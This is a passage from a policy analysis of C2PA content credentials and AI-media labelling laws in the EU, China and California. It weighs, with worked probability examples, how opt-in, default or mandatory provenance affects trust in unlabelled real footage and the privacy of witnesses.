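However, people who want to deny evidence can already find other excuses, and have dismissed real images by pointing to a reflection on a plane or a sealed window. In the experiment that compared the two kinds of denial, claiming misinformation worked at least as well as a denial without that claim. If the choice of excuse makes little difference, citing a missing credential may only replace another excuse, without helping the liar. Credentials would also make some denials harder. A politician who calls a signed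 broadcast recording a deepfake would have to explain how the forger obtained a valid signature.

That protection would mainly cover footage from people who have supported equipment and no reason to hide. The recordings that powerful people most want to deny often come from those who lack the equipment or have a reason to hide. Researchers could settle part of this question by adding a reply that points to the missing credential to Schiff and colleagues' design, and showing it with recordings from both broadcasters and bystanders.

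In a report on a meeting it co-hosted in Geneva in July, WITNESS (2026) describes the denial of real atrocity footage as "a dominant threat" in the conflicts it documents. WITNESS is well placed to notice such denials because it works directly with people who film abuses, but it gives no count of them and does not link them to missing credentials.

### People who cannot sign their footage, or dare not

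Most people cannot sign footage because their phones do not support it. In its harms assessment, C2PA (2024) also mentions people who get online through schemes such as Free Basics, in which mobile operators in poorer countries offer a limited set of websites at low cost. It expects developers to neglect languages with small markets. As a precedent, it cites Myanmar, where the dominant typeface did not follow the international standard for encoding text and caused technical problems for many app makers.

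Fees for some tools are another barrier. Small developers who write software for particular communities may also struggle to get onto C2PA's list of trusted signers. Viewers' apps could then fail to recognise the provenance records on footage made with that software.

In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) describe a similar problem in election observation. A researcher who had worked on credentials for an observation mission said that signatures from certificates not on the list produced warnings of "unknown" origin, which would confuse viewers and cause distrust. This is the closest to a case of provenance technology casting doubt on real footage, but it involves an unrecognised credential rather than a missing one, and the researcher was predicting viewers' reactions, not measuring them.

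Kaye and Dixon go further and argue that, within the system, missing C2PA signals indicate untrustworthiness. Their main example is again a faulty record, for which viewers see the message "something unknown or untrusted happened". A photograph that never had a record would show no such message, so their argument applies more clearly to people who try to take part and fail than to people who never try.

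Other people could attach credentials but have good reason not to. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which credentials could expose people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs editing software, which by default attaches her account details to everything she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are organising and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, without realising that it carries her name.

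In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone but signs its work openly elsewhere. All its files carry the signature of the same software. A hostile government searches public records for that signature, finds the organisation's name on its other videos, and combines this with what it knows about who is working in the area. The search reveals little if thousands of people in the region use the software, but it comes close to identifying the source if only six do.

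WITNESS had about thirty experts review the report, but these stories are invented, so they show that the harm is technically possible, not that it has happened. In them, the filmmaker and the organisation both tried to be careful, and a witness with a phone and no training would be less likely to spot the danger. That person would be safer leaving footage unsigned, though the missing credential might make it less credible.

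It may be possible to sign media without being identified. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) discusses methods that range from a pseudonym to full anonymity. One example is a photographer of human rights abuses who wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without giving a name. The agency also wants to be unable to identify the photographer, because a court or government could otherwise force it to do so. Such a signature would help people affiliated with an agency, but not a passer-by who has no affiliation to prove. It also would not protect the organisation in WITNESS's scenario if the record still revealed which software it used.

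Removing details afterwards is only a partial remedy. C2PA lets people delete some statements from a record, such as the location, but as Kaye and Dixon explain, the record then shows that something was removed and usually what kind of information it was. C2PA does not let anyone delete statements about edits.

Experts in rich countries design and run most tools for verifying digital evidence, and Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) fear that this will weaken the ability of frontline communities to establish what happened to them. They describe work with the Rohingya, supported by WITNESS, that built people's own skills and treated them as the experts. This approach doesn't depend on every witness owning a new phone, but it needs time and training that someone filming an unexpected attack will not have had.

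### C2PA's assessment, and the replies of its supporters

C2PA anticipated much of this in its June 2024 harms assessment, which warns that the system could create an "implied falsehood" (the implied falsity effect) around media without credentials. This could discredit legitimate sources, particularly people who cannot or prefer not to use supported devices. C2PA rated the harm High for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and overall impact, a rating it gave to only seven of the 34 harms.

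Another of the seven is a "two tier trust system", in which the public trusts media organisations that can afford the tools and doubts smaller outlets and citizen journalists. C2PA says elsewhere that it does not intend to create such a division.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. According to C2PA, a task force agreed on them internally after consulting experts among its members and drawing on work by WITNESS, which is also a member. The rating still matters because the people who know the system best and have a stake in its success did not consider the problem remote.

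In its list of mitigations, C2PA (2024) replies that the standard is open, voluntary and available worldwide. It does not rule out older devices, requires no sensitive information, and allows anonymous and pseudonymous signing. The software can work entirely offline, and C2PA's guidance recommends that creators decide what goes into a record.

The list gives the same response to "implied falsehood" as to forged or misleading records, and that response is mostly about security and honest display. The most relevant measure appears under a different harm, where C2PA says its design guidance aims to avoid disenfranchising people who do not use credentials. C2PA also recommends warning large social media companies against making credentials compulsory while many people lack access to them.

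These replies deal better with privacy than with access. Even if the standard does not exclude old phones, somebody still has to build the software for them, and in 2024 C2PA was still developing its guidance on simple versions. C2PA also says the tools are not expected to work with pirated software. As Kaye and Dixon point out, C2PA cannot enforce its advice, so a manufacturer could attach names by default without breaking the standard.

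WITNESS regards provenance as necessary but asks for safeguards before wide adoption. WITNESS (2025) argues that records should show how a picture was made, not who made it. It also worries that courts could dismiss evidence of human rights violations for lacking signed metadata, and that people would trust one journalist's image over another's because only one of them had the tools. In separate advice on technical standards, WITNESS (2025) recommends that oversight continue after a standard is published, which would make someone responsible for checking whether the harms C2PA predicted are occurring.

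C2PA protects people at risk by letting them choose not to sign their footage. Almost everyone else's footage is also unlabelled, so theirs does not stand out now. It will if most other people's real footage comes to carry a visible credential.

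## Opt-in, default or mandatory provenance

Whether most real footage carries a credential depends largely on who decides to attach one. With opt-in provenance, such as Apple's Reference mode, the person filming turns credentials on, while with default provenance the camera attaches them unless the owner turns them off. Lawmakers can also make marks compulsory, as the European Union and China do for AI-made media only. California also requires marks on AI-made media, and from 2028 it will require new cameras and phones to attach provenance records by default.

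### When the person filming decides

Opt-in provenance leaves the work and cost to the person recording, who needs a supported device, has to find the setting and, with a Sony camera, has to buy a licence. But recordings carry a provenance record only if their makers ask for one, which makes opt-in the safest arrangement for people who need to stay anonymous.

Opt-in provenance also keeps coverage low. Most people who turn credentials on will be press photographers and others who expect someone to question their pictures, so a missing credential will be almost no evidence that a member of the public's picture is fake. The drawback is that accidental witnesses will rarely have credentials for their footage. Someone who films a bridge collapsing cannot add the camera's record afterwards, even if strangers call the video fake.

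### Marks on AI-made media only

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. It also requires organisations that use a generator to make a deepfake to disclose this to the audience. The marking duty has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

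The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to marking images, audio and video with both signed metadata, which records that AI made or altered the file, and an invisible watermark, because a single technique is rarely enough. Recording a fuller history of the file is optional. The code relaxes its rules on protecting signing keys for generators that people run on their own computers, where marking was already weakest. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Companies that have not signed must prove their compliance in some other way.

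AI files already in circulation before 2 August need no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Several years of unmarked synthetic images will therefore stay online beside unmarked photographs, and the labelled share of AI-made media (w) will rise more slowly than the law's dates suggest.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden labels in the metadata. Under Article 6, a platform that finds the hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares AI use, it must tell viewers that the content is possibly AI-generated. If there is no hidden label or declaration but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

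The "suspected" notice is the riskiest of these for real footage because it can depend on a detector's guess. Suppose a feed has 800 real files and 200 AI-made ones, and the detector catches 70% of the AI-made files and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 140 AI-made files and 40 real ones. About 93% of the files without a notice would be real, up from 80% of the whole feed, so the 760 unflagged real files would become more believable. The other 40 would carry an official notice casting doubt on them, and viewers tend to believe AI labels even when they are wrong.

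China's rules give the owners of real footage some protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the rules penalise mislabelling human-made content as AI-generated, as well as removing labels. California's Act does not make such mislabelling an offence. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it is easy to do, because a person can feed a real picture into a generator and get it back unchanged except for an added watermark. As more generators add watermarks, more tools can be used this way.

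California's original Act, passed in 2024, required large generators to put a hidden disclosure in their output and to offer users a visible one. An amendment signed on 30 September 2026 extends the hidden disclosure requirement to every generator open to the public in the state and drops the requirement to offer a visible one. Senator Becker, who wrote the amendment, argued that visible labels send a signal "implying that unlabeled content is authentic", whether or not it is. This is the implied authenticity effect, which lawmakers rarely give as a reason for a bill. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy otherwise supported the bill, but objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to see where content came from.

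The amended text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), also exempts "minor modifications" such as cropping, colour changes and removing noise, so a generator would not have to mark a photograph like Eric Paré's, in which AI had only reduced the noise. The list does not include erasing a speck or a rubbish bin with a generative tool, so Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji would probably still get a mark.

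Generator companies and platforms bear most of the cost of marking AI-made media. People who film real events bear none, and they keep their anonymity because their cameras add nothing to the file. An exception, raised by the advocacy group Disability Rights California, is people who speak through AI voice tools because of conditions such as ALS. A mark on that audio could make their own words look synthetic and reveal their disability. The legislature exempted such tools until 2029, after which their hidden disclosure must state that they are assistive technology. That statement corrects the impression that the words are synthetic, but it may make the disability more apparent.

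### Default credentials on cameras and phones

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (AB 853, 2025) covers any device that records photographs, video or sound, including phones and voice recorders, if the manufacturer first produced it for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. The device must give its owner the option of a hidden disclosure containing the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, and it must embed hidden disclosures by default. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

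The words "first produced" in the rule seem to refer to new models, so a phone that went on sale in 2027 could probably still be sold for years without adding a provenance record. Apple's Reference mode would not satisfy the rule on its own, because the owner has to turn it on.

The section on cameras also does not say that the record must be signed. Ordinary photo metadata already contains the camera's make and model and the time of the picture, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of the bill, acknowledges that such devices have embedded some hidden disclosures for years. The wording might therefore let a manufacturer comply with metadata that anybody can edit, whereas the disclosure that AI generators must add has to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. If manufacturers relied on editable metadata, platforms would either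 show camera records that forgers could fake or ignore most camera records.

Manufacturers initially pay for default credentials, and some resisted. The Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill was premature because compliance tools were not yet widely available. The bill's author agreed to a two-year delay because the technology for adding provenance records to some kinds of recording was still developing.

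People who do not want a record have to know that it exists and turn it off. An earlier draft of the bill would have made this easier by requiring devices to tell owners about the settings when they first recorded something, show an indicator whenever the record was being added, and include a way to opt out. None of these requirements is in the enacted text. The words "option" and "by default" still imply that owners can turn the record off, but a manufacturer could put the switch deep in a menu.

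The required record contains no name, location or serial number, but it includes the exact time and the phone model, which could help an employer or police force narrow down who filmed something. A witness who needs to hide her identity is therefore worse off than under opt-in, unless she remembers to change the setting.

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in a standard format, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it. A further amendment, AB 2713, makes clear that they need not keep or display personal information (CalMatters, 2026). Mass messaging services count as platforms only if users can send content to more than 100 people at once, so records could still disappear in small group chats.

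By a rough calculation, coverage would grow slowly. Suppose that from 2028 a fifth of the phones in use are replaced each year by models that add provenance records, that 90% of owners leave the setting on, and that three-quarters of the resulting files reach viewers with a visible credential. The labelled share of real media (a) would then rise by about 13.5 percentage points a year and level off just below 70% at the start of 2033. It would pass 33%, the share of deepfakes that now carry a label, around mid-2030.

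That estimate is for places where every manufacturer follows the rule. AB 853 covers only devices made for sale in California, and companies could turn the feature off elsewhere, as Apple has done with Reference Image in China. Phones in poorer countries also tend to stay in use longer. The value of a could stay close to zero for a bystander in Lagos even after it passed 50% in Los Angeles.

### What each arrangement does to unlabelled real footage

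The formula for missing labels can be used to compare the arrangements, given a guess at the coverage each would produce. The table lists guesses for a and w at an early stage and an established stage, with 80% of the feed real. The last column repeats the established stage for fakes whose makers avoid every AI label.

| Arrangement | Early a and w | Chance an unlabelled file is real | Established a and w | Chance an unlabelled file is real | If forgers avoid all labels |
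|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in credentials | 0.01, 0.33 | 86% | 0.10, 0.33 | 84% | 78% |
| Compulsory marks on AI-made media only | 0.01, 0.50 | 89% | 0.01, 0.70 | 93% | 80% |
| Default credentials, AI labels as today | 0.30, 0.33 | 81% | 0.70, 0.33 | 64% | 55% |
| Default credentials and compulsory AI marks | 0.30, 0.50 | 85% | 0.70, 0.70 | 80% | 55% |

Marking only AI-made media is best for the credibility of unlabelled real footage, and the small gain for unlabelled photographs in the German experiment is consistent with this. But this policy gives real footage no proof that it is authentic, and any fake that escapes labelling also gains credibility.

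The last column shows that belief in an unlabelled clip falls to 55% under both default arrangements when the forger ignores a marking law. Someone forging evidence of a massacre will do so, even though companies that sell image generators will comply. Compulsory marks then do nothing to offset the growing share of real media with credentials. The neutral result for combining default credentials with compulsory AI marks, when both reach 70% of their targets, is therefore too optimistic.

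People may also lose more confidence in unlabelled items than the formula predicts. In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, stamps covered equal shares of true and false headlines, yet participants became less willing to share the unstamped true ones. If credentials and AI marks worked the same way, labelling equal shares of real and AI-generated footage would not fully protect the credibility of unlabelled real footage.

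California's provenance duties began with generators in 2026, move to platforms in 2027 and reach cameras in 2028. This order helps during the transition because the labelled share of AI-made media has time to rise before many real files have credentials. If that share (w) were 0.70, a missing credential would still be slight evidence that a clip was real even when two-thirds of real media had credentials, except where a determined forger was a real possibility.

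### Who gains and who loses from a default

The strongest argument for default credentials is that they reach people who never thought about provenance. The woman who filmed the collapsing bridge would have a record without doing anything. With 70% coverage, 560 of every 800 real files would carry a credential, and viewers would have to judge the other 240 without one. Senate Judiciary Committee records show that the consumer organisation Consumer Reports supported the bill because it would enable marks on authentic recordings as well as AI-made ones.

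The strongest argument against default provenance is that the 240 people without credentials are worse off than if nobody had credentials. They are not a random selection, and include people with old or cheap phones and people who turned the record off to protect themselves.

Both arguments can be measured in the same units. Suppose that viewers fully believe a real file with a credential and reason carefully about the rest, that 80% of the feed is real, and that w is 0.33. Without any credentials, they would give each unlabelled real file an 86% chance of being real. The table shows what happens to 800 real files as coverage rises. A total loss of 52 is equivalent to viewers going from fully believing 52 files to fully disbelieving them.

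| Real media with a credential | Real files without one | Belief in each of those | Total belief they lose | Total belief the others gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 560 | 81% | 28 | 34 |
| 50% | 400 | 75% | 43 | 57 |
| 70% | 240 | 64% | 52 | 80 |
| 90% | 80 | 37% | 39 | 103 |

Overall, real media gain credibility at every level of coverage, which supports the case for a default. This generally holds for viewers who reason this way, because a credential gives them extra information about what is real. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss at low coverage, but more than twice as large at 90%.

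The case against labelling is strongest at intermediate coverage. The total loss of belief in unlabelled files peaks when a little over 70% of real media have credentials, about where the rough calculation for California levels off. At that level, the gains outweigh the losses only if a point of belief lost by an unlabelled file matters less than about 1.6 times as much as a point gained by a labelled one. Someone who thinks a war crimes witness needs to be believed far more than a holiday photographer does could reasonably reject that trade. At 90% coverage the total loss is smaller, but it falls very heavily on the few people whose media still lack credentials.

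Real viewers would probably react more weakly. If they discounted both kinds of label as heavily as participants in the German experiment discounted AI labels, 70% coverage would lower belief in an unlabelled real file by two or three points instead of 21. Labelled files would also gain less, since a badge alone barely raised image credibility in the experiment by Trattner and colleagues.

Differences in coverage between countries strengthen the case against default credentials. Suppose that 5% of real clips from a particular country carry a credential. With w at 0.33, a viewer who sees a clip from there without one should be about 85% sure it is real. A viewer in California who is used to 70% coverage, and applies that figure to the foreign clip, would be only 64% sure. Default credentials in rich countries could therefore reduce trust in footage from places where nothing has changed.

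### Coverage as a trigger for policy

Viewers should treat a missing credential as a warning only once enough real files have credentials. How many is enough depends on how much of the feed is real and how many AI-made files have labels. The table gives the share of real files that must have credentials before an unlabelled file is more likely to be fake than real.

| Share of the feed that is real | No AI-made files labelled | 33% labelled | 70% labelled |
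|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 83% | 93% |
| 60% | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 70% |

In a mostly real feed, coverage would have to be very high before rejecting unlabelled clips made sense. In a feed that is half synthetic, one-third coverage would be enough at the present rate of AI labelling. The column with no AI labels applies to fakes made to deceive, and its thresholds are much lower. AI-made media are becoming more common, so the threshold could fall as actual coverage rises, narrowing the gap between them.

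None of these laws makes its requirements depend on measured coverage. California's rule for cameras starts on a fixed date, whatever share of phones can comply. From January 2027, the large platforms will have to check uploads for provenance data, so they will be able to count how many posts carry a camera's record. If they published those counts by country, viewers and regulators could use them instead of guesses like the ones in these tables.

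Web browsers offer a precedent for waiting until adoption is widespread. When Google announced in February 2018 that Chrome would mark every unencrypted web page as "Not secure" from July, more than two-thirds of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted. However, website owners could respond to the warning by adding encryption, whereas someone who filmed a video on an old phone cannot go back and sign it.

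### What to show when a credential is missing

Even if coverage stays the same, a platform can make a missing credential more or less noticeable. The simplest choice is to show nothing on files without one. C2PA's design guidance describes four levels of detail, the first of which is an indicator that a file has a credential and whether it is valid. A file without a credential doesn't trigger the indicator, so an app that follows the guidance displays nothing for it.

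Showing no notice on unlabelled files protects real footage, because people tend to infer too little from missing information, as the players did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. The same tendency helps forgers, who can delete a record that names an AI tool and publish a file that looks like any other unlabelled one. At present levels of coverage, this drawback seems acceptable, since watermarks can still identify some of those files.

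The alternative is a notice such as "No origin information available". A careful viewer would learn nothing new from it, because the missing badge already conveys the same fact. Its effect would come from drawing attention to the absence. With today's coverage, about 926 posts in a feed of 1,000 would carry the notice, including nearly all the real ones. Viewers might soon ignore it or read it as a warning about everything.

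The nearest experimental evidence is discouraging. Participants in Feng and colleagues' study lost trust in an honest post when its provenance record was incomplete. A general deepfake warning above a real video also made viewers doubt the video. But a gap in an existing record is more suspicious than no record at all, so a "no information" notice might well have a smaller effect.

California may push platforms towards such notices. AB 2713 requires large platforms to make it "clearly and conspicuously available" whether content has provenance data attached. A platform could read this as a duty to state when the data is missing as well as when it is present. It could also put the information in a panel that opens when somebody taps a post, which would avoid placing a notice over every bystander's video. The text doesn't specify how conspicuous the information must be when there is no provenance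 data.

If platforms do show a notice, it could explain why a record might be missing. "No origin record. Most phones do not create one" would give viewers a reason to ignore the absence, as long as it was true. Platforms would have to update the wording as the share of phones that create records changed, and different countries would need different versions.

A more selective design would comment on a missing credential only when the source normally supplies one. Suppose an account has posted 200 real pictures, 190 of them with credentials, and the next arrives without one. If viewers were previously 99% sure that the account's pictures were real, and anyone who broke into the account would leave a fake unlabelled, they should now be about 83% sure that this one is real. That drop is a good reason for the platform to add a line such as "This account usually attaches an origin record", and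 for a reporter to call the account's owner. The platform would not add the line to a phone video from a stranger who has no history of attaching credentials.

This rule comes closest to what the formula recommends, but it would expose people who sign only some of their work. A human rights group that signs its reports but leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone would attract the notice at the wrong moment. Platforms could let account holders switch the notice off in advance, though a hacker who got into the account might do the same. Adopting credentials would also become riskier for a small newsroom, since any lapse in signing would count against it.

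A platform could instead add a positive mark to real media, such as the "Human-made" label that Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest or YouTube's "Captured with a camera". YouTube's label depends on a signed record, and its wording is more precise, because a painting is also human-made. A label that uploaders could choose for themselves would be worse than none. If 80% of files were real, and the uploaders of 60% of real files and 30% of fakes chose the label, a file with it would have an 89% chance of being real, and a file without it only 70%. A dishonest uploader who chose the label would then be more believable than an honest one who didn't.

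Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing opt-in, default and mandatory provenance, though companies may have unreleased results. Leibowicz (2024), in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, describes a March 2024 workshop at which some industry participants said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and caused distrust of accurate content. She does not name the companies or the labels, so readers cannot tell whether the distrust spread to items without a label.

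Before the laws took effect, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023) recommended that policymakers consider what viewers would infer about unlabelled content as well as labelled content. The drafters of the European code planned to "preferably test" the EU's new label icons before releasing them, according to a version the European Commission published in March 2026. Those icons mark AI-made media, so even a thorough test would not show how Europeans judge a real photograph without a credential.
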